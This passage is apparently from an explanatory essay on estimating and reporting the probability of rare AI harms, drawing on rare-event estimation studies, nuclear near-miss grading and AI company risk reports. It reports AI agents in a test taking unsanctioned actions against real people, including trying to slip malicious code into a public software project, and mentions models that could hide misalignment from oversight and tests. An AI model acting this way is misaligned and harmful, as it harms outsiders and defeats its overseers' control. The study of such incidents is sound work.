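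loss = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

where q is the true probability, p is the estimate, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the penalty for zero finite. The true probability always has the lowest loss, so the rule is proper, and α determines which errors cost more. At α = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate cost practically the same. At α = 2, the underestimate costs nearly five times as much.

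Which method did best depended on α. With α = 1.5, splitting did best on two of the models and tied on the third. With α = 2, the method that overestimates did better, because overestimates were penalized less than underestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors looking for catastrophic failures may prefer such a method. This is reasonable for deciding which failures to investigate, but risky for an estimate that will go into a larger calculation. If a risk model multiplies three factors that are each set ten times too high for safety's sake, the result is 1,000 times too high, and readers can't tell how much of it is caution.

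The comparison did not include the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues, so it can't show which approach is better. Even the reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events, since four billion inputs should produce a one-in-a-billion event only about four times.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces a rare event by altering a copy of the model so that the event becomes common, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered copy produces the event in 10% of runs, and the original is a million times less likely to write each of those outputs, the original's rate is one in ten million. They used two models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate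 on average. They also point out that finding an input that makes a model fail does not show how often the model fails. A single failure found after a long search shows little more than that the probability is above zero.

### A rate belongs to the conditions of its test

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The rate they measure is then P(behaviour | safeguards off), and it also depends on the task and the tools.

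In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a cybersecurity exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

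| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs had been independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 36%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained episode, and some agents reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

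The 21% also applies only to a very unusual situation. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real, and says it cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

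A forecast for public use would need at least four more numbers:

- the share of sessions in which an agent faces a comparable task with similar access;
- the rate of such actions in those sessions with the safeguards on;
- the share of attempts that get past other people's defences;
- the share of successful attempts that lead to a large harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that these four probabilities are one in 10,000, 2%, 1% and 0.1%. Multiplying them gives two in 100 billion per session, or about a 2% chance of a large harm in a year with a billion sessions. That chance would be 80% if the true probabilities were all three times as high, and 0.025% if they were all a third as high. AISI's measurement is relevant to only one of the four, and to estimate that one the analyst still has to guess how much the safeguards help.

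A rate measured with safeguards off can still matter for deployment, because people sometimes get around safeguards or steal a model. Suppose users set agents this same task, with working safeguards in 99.9% of sessions. If the rate of unsanctioned actions is 0.01% with safeguards and 21% without, the overall rate is about 0.03%. A developer who reports only the 0.01% leaves out the one session in 1,000 without safeguards, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall rate.

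### How nuclear regulators grade near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent decades estimating how close incidents came to disaster. It set up its accident precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A review group had recommended this kind of analysis the year before.

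For each serious incident, engineers adjust a risk model of the plant to match what happened and calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes incidents that disturbed the plant, such as an emergency shutdown, from hidden faults. Engineers treat a disturbance as certain and calculate the conditional probability of core damage. For a hidden fault during which no disturbance occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A broken generator that raised the yearly probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, and went unnoticed for three months, would have added about 2 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage over those months.

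| Probability of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least one in a million | Precursor |
| At least one in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least one in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The threshold for disturbances can be higher than one in a million, depending on the plant.

In 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio turned out to have cracked nozzles and a degraded reactor vessel head, along with possible faults in its emergency cooling. The core was undamaged, but the NRC calculated that these conditions had raised the probability of core damage by 0.6 percentage points, or about one chance in 170.

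A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 looked more dramatic than the deterioration at Davis-Besse but was about one-thousandth as serious. The reactor shut down automatically, and the fire took 41 minutes to put out. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the chance of core damage at six in a million, below the threshold for that plant, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

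Precursors vary so much in severity that their number is a poor measure of risk. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If American plants had avoided half of the other 72, the count would have fallen by almost 50% but the risk by less than 18%.

### Applying the method to AI agents

In the most serious of AISI's cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and only narrowly. As in the experiments on near misses, readers may find this either reassuring or alarming. An estimate of the probability of harm given such an attempt would help them more.

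A precursor analysis would start from the attempt and estimate the chance that the maintainer would have approved the code, that it would then have spread before anyone noticed, and that it would then have caused a large loss. Estimates of 5%, 20% and 1% multiply to one in 10,000, an important precursor on the nuclear scale. But estimates of 30%, 50% and 5% are also defensible, and they give about one in 130, which is worse than Davis-Besse. Estimates of 1%, 5% and 0.1% are defensible too, and they give one in two million, which is too low to count as a precursor.

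Nuclear engineers can narrow such a range because they have a model of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often maintainers approve malicious code from AI agents. With the maintainers' consent, security researchers could collect some by submitting harmless code with planted flaws and counting how often they approve it.

The alternative is to count near misses and see how many end in catastrophe. This requires many cases but no model. Five independent near misses without a catastrophe do not rule out a 45% conditional probability of catastrophe given a near miss at the 95% confidence level, because that probability would still produce five such cases in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Ruling out a probability of 1% would take 299 near misses without a catastrophe.

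Even this calculation requires agreement on what counts as one near miss. The upper limit would be 15% if AISI's 19 actions were 19 independent near misses, and 26% if they were 10, one for each run. If they were a single episode, the limit would be 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

Choosing cases by their outcome can make the calculation meaningless. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island off its list of significant precursors because that accident damaged the core. Anyone who used the list to work out how often serious incidents end in core damage would get zero, however dangerous the plants were. Analysts of AI incidents need to define the type of event first and then include every case, whatever the outcome.

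A near miss raises the estimated frequency of incidents but lowers the estimated chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster expects one incident a year, with a 1% chance that it becomes a catastrophe. Five then happen in one year, and all end safely. If the forecaster gives the 1% about as much weight as an estimate based on 100 earlier cases, it falls only to 0.95%. But if the forecaster now expects five incidents a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to nearly 5%.

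### What a rising count means

Organisations other than AISI also reported such behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes disclosures by two testing bodies on 4 August as part of a growing series. OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise outside systems in July, sometimes successfully. Both companies had also reported incidents of their own.

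The number of public incidents depends on how many happen, how many of those somebody detects, and how many of those somebody discloses. In this invented example, the count rises tenfold even though the agents behave as before.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidents | 25 | 50 |
| Detected | 5 (20%) | 25 (50%) |
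| Disclosed | 2 (40% of those detected) | 20 (80% of those detected) |

**Searching** has increased at AISI. Its general security monitoring picked up the first signs, and staff then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour and adding monitoring during tests. Both should turn up incidents that it would previously have missed. If the audit finds old cases, the problem is older than it seemed, and the apparent jump in the summer of 2026 was partly due to closer searching.

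Selective disclosure can bias the apparent severity of incidents as well as their apparent number. Suppose 100 incidents occur and five do real damage. If companies disclose 60 of the 95 harmless ones but only one of the five damaging ones, fewer than 2% of the disclosed incidents did damage, compared with 5% of all incidents. The bias could also make incidents look more severe than they are, since outsiders often notice damage and minor incidents are easy to keep quiet. Federal rules limit this problem for American nuclear operators by requiring them to report specified events. But the NRC's figures still depend on what it looks for, and it has changed its screening criteria over the years. It began including earthquakes in its analysis of all hidden faults in 2018, and high winds in 2020, so the same fault can get a higher score today than in 2015.

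The systems also change. AISI says it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A clean record with last year's models is therefore weak evidence about this year's. An alarming record can also go out of date, because AISI is tightening its network controls and the next 122 runs will take place under different conditions.

Some apparent trends are due to chance. The NRC tested nine groups of precursors for trends over the decade to 2024 and found one, a decrease at one type of reactor, with a p-value of 0.05. In nine independent tests with no real trends, the chance of at least one p-value that low is 37%. The NRC's groups overlap, so the exact figure will differ, but one borderline result out of nine is weak evidence of a real trend. Anyone who sorts AI incidents by company, model and type of behaviour will probably find some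 category that seems to be rising, even if none is.

Comparisons within a single exercise avoid several of these problems. AISI ran all seven models together in one exercise and reviewed every run, so closer scrutiny or more open reporting can't explain why Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and five other models in none of 44. Clustering might explain part of the gap, since agents could build on what earlier ones had left behind. Repeating the exercise with old and new models side by side, and clearing away those leftovers between runs, would be a much better way than counting headlines to tell whether the behaviour is becoming more common. Readers can make such comparisons only if testers publish the number of runs without incidents, as AISI did.

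## How risk reports state these probabilities and how to correct them

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published at least five ratings of the risk that its own models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, all in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the models in use in summer 2025. Later ratings appear in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, its *Risk Report* (2026), and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model.

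| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report (Bowman and colleagues) | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Report on Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Update on Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Risk Report (Anthropic) | "low" |
| September 2026 | System card for Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | "low" |

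None of these ratings includes a probability or a time period. "Not negligible" rules out little besides zero. The April rating gives the direction of a change but not its size. The scope also changed. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes work, but in April it left out "honest mistakes".

The move to "low" in August followed recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosures of those incidents. A news report carried by the broker Webull says Anthropic believes its existing arguments would probably still support "very low".

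It is sensible to raise a risk rating when the argument behind it becomes less trustworthy, but a one-word rating can't show that this is why it rose. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is right and 1% if it is wrong. If the chance that it is wrong goes from 2% to 10%, the total risk goes from 0.12% to 0.19%, even though the risk if the argument is right is still 0.1%. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell this apart from a discovery that the models are more dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

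### Adding up words

The August report does break the rating down into claims. The central one is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this second claim with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and tests before release each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and the way Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

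Whether four arguments with moderate ratings justify an overall rating of "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means that an argument alone would lower an even chance to 20%, and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the arguments are independent, multiplying the odds gives a combined probability of 1.8%. If they all rest on the observation that nobody has caught a model behaving this way, the combined probability may be no lower than 20%.

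Some of the arguments depend on the central claim, because a model that was good at hiding its behaviour could also have passed the tests before release. If the central claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all four arguments would be worthless in that case, the 1.8% rises to 6.6%. These numbers are invented because Anthropic's wording doesn't supply the ones needed for this calculation.

Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. The February Risk Report rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research as very low, and METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises that review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk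 is low. METR and Anthropic could both say "low" with estimates ten times apart, so it is hard to know how much they agree.

The August review also had a narrow basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can check the report's reasoning but cannot verify its facts.

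The facts behind a risk report can be wrong for months. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), reports that an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The February Risk Report, published during this period, did not consider those contractor platforms as a source of risk.

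Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and a close reading of 62 found no clear malicious use. So there is no sign that the gap led to harm, but an estimate that assumed the filters worked everywhere would have had a false premise. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery makes other unknown problems more likely.

### Classes, thresholds and the law

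For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic sorts models by capability. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). This classification does not directly measure the probability of an attack, and its thresholds can change. According to iXBT, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that significantly help attackers but now covers only those that can functionally replace scarce human expertise, so a model could fall below it without becoming safer.

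Regulators have done more to define the size of a harm than its probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The thresholds for harm are exact, but "plausibly" could mean a probability of 10% or one in 10,000.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to model systemic risks and estimate them. It calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Companies therefore have little guidance on whether a word, a range or a probability distribution is enough to comply.

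### The case against numbers

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, but extinction from AI has no good comparison class. They can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones and use physics to calculate the size that would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork unless the forecaster has a relevant track record.

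They also doubt that such a record is possible. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

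That calculation overstates the problem, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that only one question in 100 is about an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the accurate forecaster would have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score after roughly 1,400 questions. This is still several times the 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project's data. Their more serious objection is that a good record on other rare events might not carry over to AI.

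Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Published medians can anchor later surveys. They also argue that a forecaster unsure of a probability should report the upper end of a range, because an estimate of zero risks an infinite penalty.

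This last argument is weaker, as they partly concede in a footnote. A forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely should report about 0.5%. That is closer to the top of the range in ratio terms, but it is also the right number for calculating expected harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that is independent of these points. They argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who can reasonably ask why, and that a forecast of 3% is a poor answer. They also think the meaning of these estimates is usually lost by the time they reach policymakers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic if it were about a thousand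 times lower.

### Replies to it

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter replied that policies should also help if the risk is high.

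People who decline to give a number still judge the risk, because anyone who decides against a costly precaution is acting as if the risk were below some level. Leaving out the number also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose an official puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, the yearly chance of a large AI-assisted attack on the power grid at 1%, and the risk of catastrophe after such an attack at one in 1,000. These numbers contradict each other, since the last two imply a yearly risk of catastrophe of at least ten in a million. If she had called the three risks "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying", nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

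Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing risk. In late January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine "a distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance at 34% in mid-December, and their estimate was 45% on the day he spoke and 70% two weeks later, shortly before the invasion. But one success with probabilities this large is no evidence that forecasters can follow a risk as it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

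A commenter raised a harder objection, that AI risk has no clear baseline. The baseline for an asteroid impact is that nobody tries to deflect it, but companies make AI systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A single figure for "the risk from AI" therefore includes an unstated guess about how much safety work companies and governments will do. Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by naming the safeguards they assumed for each number, although the commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here.

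The case against numerical forecasts is also strongest for extinction, the essay's subject. Epidemics and cyberattacks, by contrast, have happened before, and researchers can measure parts of the risk in trials. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using forecasts privately, but they ask that any published forecast come with an explanation of the process and evidence. Unlike a survey median given without reasoning, a risk report that shows how it reached 0.2% would meet much of their objection.

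### Ranges, comparisons and thresholds

A company that is unwilling to publish "0.2%" could publish a band, such as 0.1% to 1%, instead of "low". Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that produces estimates in bands and records the assumptions behind each. Bands avoid false precision, but a small rise from 0.9% to 1.1% changes the band, while a much larger rise from 0.11% to 0.9% doesn't. The company should therefore also state roughly where in the band its estimate lies.

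Comparisons are useful if it is clear what is being compared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's decision to consider both the absolute risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add in a world where other developers exist. The marginal figure alone can mislead. Suppose five companies release equally capable models that together create a 1% risk. If attackers could switch freely between models, each company could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the risk.

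Judging whether a risk is above a decision threshold requires less precision than estimating the risk. Suppose a precaution costs $1.5 billion a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage. It pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 0.3%, because half of 0.3% of $1 trillion is $1.5 billion. Two experts who estimate the risk at 0.5% and 5% should both support the precaution, despite disagreeing by a factor of ten. If their estimates were 0.2% and 0.4%, only the second expert should support it, even though the estimates are much closer.

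Anthropic already uses a numerical threshold for one warning sign, how much AI is speeding up its own development. In the September system card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, about six weeks later, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic's threshold had probably been crossed.

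The threshold lies well inside METR's interval, so the estimate can't settle the question. The answer also depends on the definition, because METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but not all of it. If AI accounts for between half and all of the extra speed, the pace attributable to AI is between 1.5 and 2 times the old one. Outsiders can at least see what this messy disagreement is about, which they couldn't if both sides had said "moderate".

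### A correction procedure

An analyst can correct most of the errors in a conditional estimate with eight changes to how a report presents it.

| Correction | Error it removes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and the period | Comparing different events, or yearly risks with longer ones | Logic |
| State a base rate and its source | Ignoring the base rate, or reusing evidence already in it | Experiments: a short course that taught comparison classes improved forecasts |
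| Add the chance that the safety argument is flawed | Treating a calculation as certain | Logic |
| Give P(S), P(H given S) and P(H given no S), and check the total | Probabilities that contradict each other | Logic; making one language model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate |
| Justify the likelihood ratio, preferably with counts | Confusing P(H given S) with P(S given H) | Experiments: people solve more such problems with counts |
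| Group signs that depend on each other | Counting evidence twice | Logic |
| Report the spread as well as the median | Hiding disagreement | Logic |
| Say in advance what would change the estimate, and revisit it | Explaining a warning away once it arrives | Logic |

Only two of the corrections have experimental support, and the experiments used puzzles and fairly common events, so even these two are untested on probabilities below 1%. It is also unclear which part of the course helped. The other corrections are logically certain to remove the error named in the table, but the corrected probabilities may still be inaccurate.

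### One invented case from start to finish

An AI company has a model that could help people make viruses. Its report covers the probability that, during 2028, access to this model contributes substantially to a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people anywhere in the world. That wording fixes the period and excludes laboratory accidents and attacks that rely on other companies' models.

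The company uses a panel's median estimate of 1% as the base rate for a model of this ability without working safeguards. It names the panel, dates the survey, and lists what its members knew. If the members had already seen the model's test scores, nobody should use those scores again to raise the 1%.

The company then argues that its filters cut the risk tenfold, to 0.1%, and gives this argument a 90% chance of being sound. If the argument is flawed, the risk goes back to 1%:

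0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

More than half of the 0.19% comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the 90% needs a source too, and the company's own record is a good one. If the company has published five safety arguments and later found a serious gap in one, it can hardly claim that only 1% are flawed, because the chance of finding a serious gap in any of the five would then be about 5%. That record is compatible with a 10% rate of flaws, but also with much higher rates.

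The warning sign is that, by the end of 2027, outside testers find a reusable prompt that gets past the filters. The company thinks this has a 5% chance if its argument is sound and a 50% chance if the argument is flawed. In this simplified example, the discovery is only evidence about the argument and does not itself help attackers. The resulting counts for a million imagined futures are as follows.

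| | Futures with the sign | Epidemics in those | Futures without the sign | Epidemics in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 45,000 | 45 | 855,000 | 855 |
| Argument flawed | 50,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Total | 95,000 | 545 | 905,000 | 1,355 |

The probability of the sign, P(S), is 9.5%. The risk of an epidemic is 0.57% with the sign (545 in 95,000) and 0.15% without it. The 1,900 epidemics in the bottom row match the original 0.19%, so the numbers are consistent. The sign appears in 29% of the futures with an epidemic and 9.5% of those without one, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

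The company can't be sure of the 5% and 50%. If the chances of the sign are 7% with a sound argument and 29% with a flawed one, the ratio is 2 and the risk after the sign is about 0.4%. If they are 0.7% and 89%, the ratio is 5 and the risk is about 0.9%. A ratio of 5 requires a sign more than 100 times as likely when the argument is flawed as when it is sound. Few tests are that good, and a company that claims this ratio on these grounds should explain why its test is.

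### Using the sign only once

The sign is also a reason to trust the safety argument less. In the table, the argument is sound in 45,000 of the 95,000 futures with the sign, so its chance of being sound drops from 90% to 47.4%. Recalculating the risk from there gives

0.474 × 0.1% + 0.526 × 1% = 0.57%

This is the same answer as before, because lowering the 90% and multiplying the odds by 3 are two ways of doing the same calculation. An analyst who does both gets 1.7%, which must be wrong because the risk would be only 1% even if the filters were certain to fail.

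A large company can easily count the same warning sign twice. The security team may lower its confidence in the filters after the discovery, and the risk team may then start from that new figure and apply the likelihood ratio for the same discovery. Someone has to record which estimates already reflect the sign.

A similar problem arises if another team, working separately, also gets past the filters with a test that has the same 5% and 50% chances. Multiplying the odds by 3 once for each discovery again gives 1.7%, but the correct answer is 0.93%. Both discoveries are evidence about the same argument, and the first had already made a flaw in it more likely than not, so the second multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

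### Spread, and what to do when the date arrives

The range from 0.4% to 0.9% covers only the uncertainty about the sign. If the argument had a 70% chance of being sound before the sign appeared, the risk afterward would be 0.8%, and with a 97% chance it would be 0.3%. The panel's disagreement changes the estimate more. Suppose the middle half of its members put the risk from a model without safeguards between 0.3% and 3%. If the filters still reduce the risk tenfold when they work, the risk after the sign runs from 0.17% to 1.7%.

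The threshold for the $1.5 billion precaution is 0.3%, and a likelihood ratio of either 2 or 5 puts the risk above it. It does matter whether the panel's 0.3% or its 3% is closer to the truth, so the company would do better to work on the base rate than on refining the ratio, which it wouldn't have learned from the median alone.

Before the testers begin, the company should publish how it will respond to each result. If the testers get past the filters by the end of 2027, the company will raise its estimate to 0.57% and take the precaution. If they don't, it will lower the estimate to 0.15%. It should add that the 0.57% assumes no new precautions, because taking the precaution would otherwise make the forecast wrong.

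When the date arrives, the company should publish the old and new estimates side by side, using the same definition of the harm, and list any other news that affected the estimates. If it has changed the definition, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons, it should give the new estimate under both definitions so that readers can tell a change in the risk from a change in the definition.

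Some evidence warrants revising an estimate before the next scheduled report. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the report, and according to iXBT, the model's review described it as mostly candid but criticised it for omitting the most informative incident. A company could commit to revising its estimate within two weeks of any event to which its own staff assign a likelihood ratio of 2 or more.
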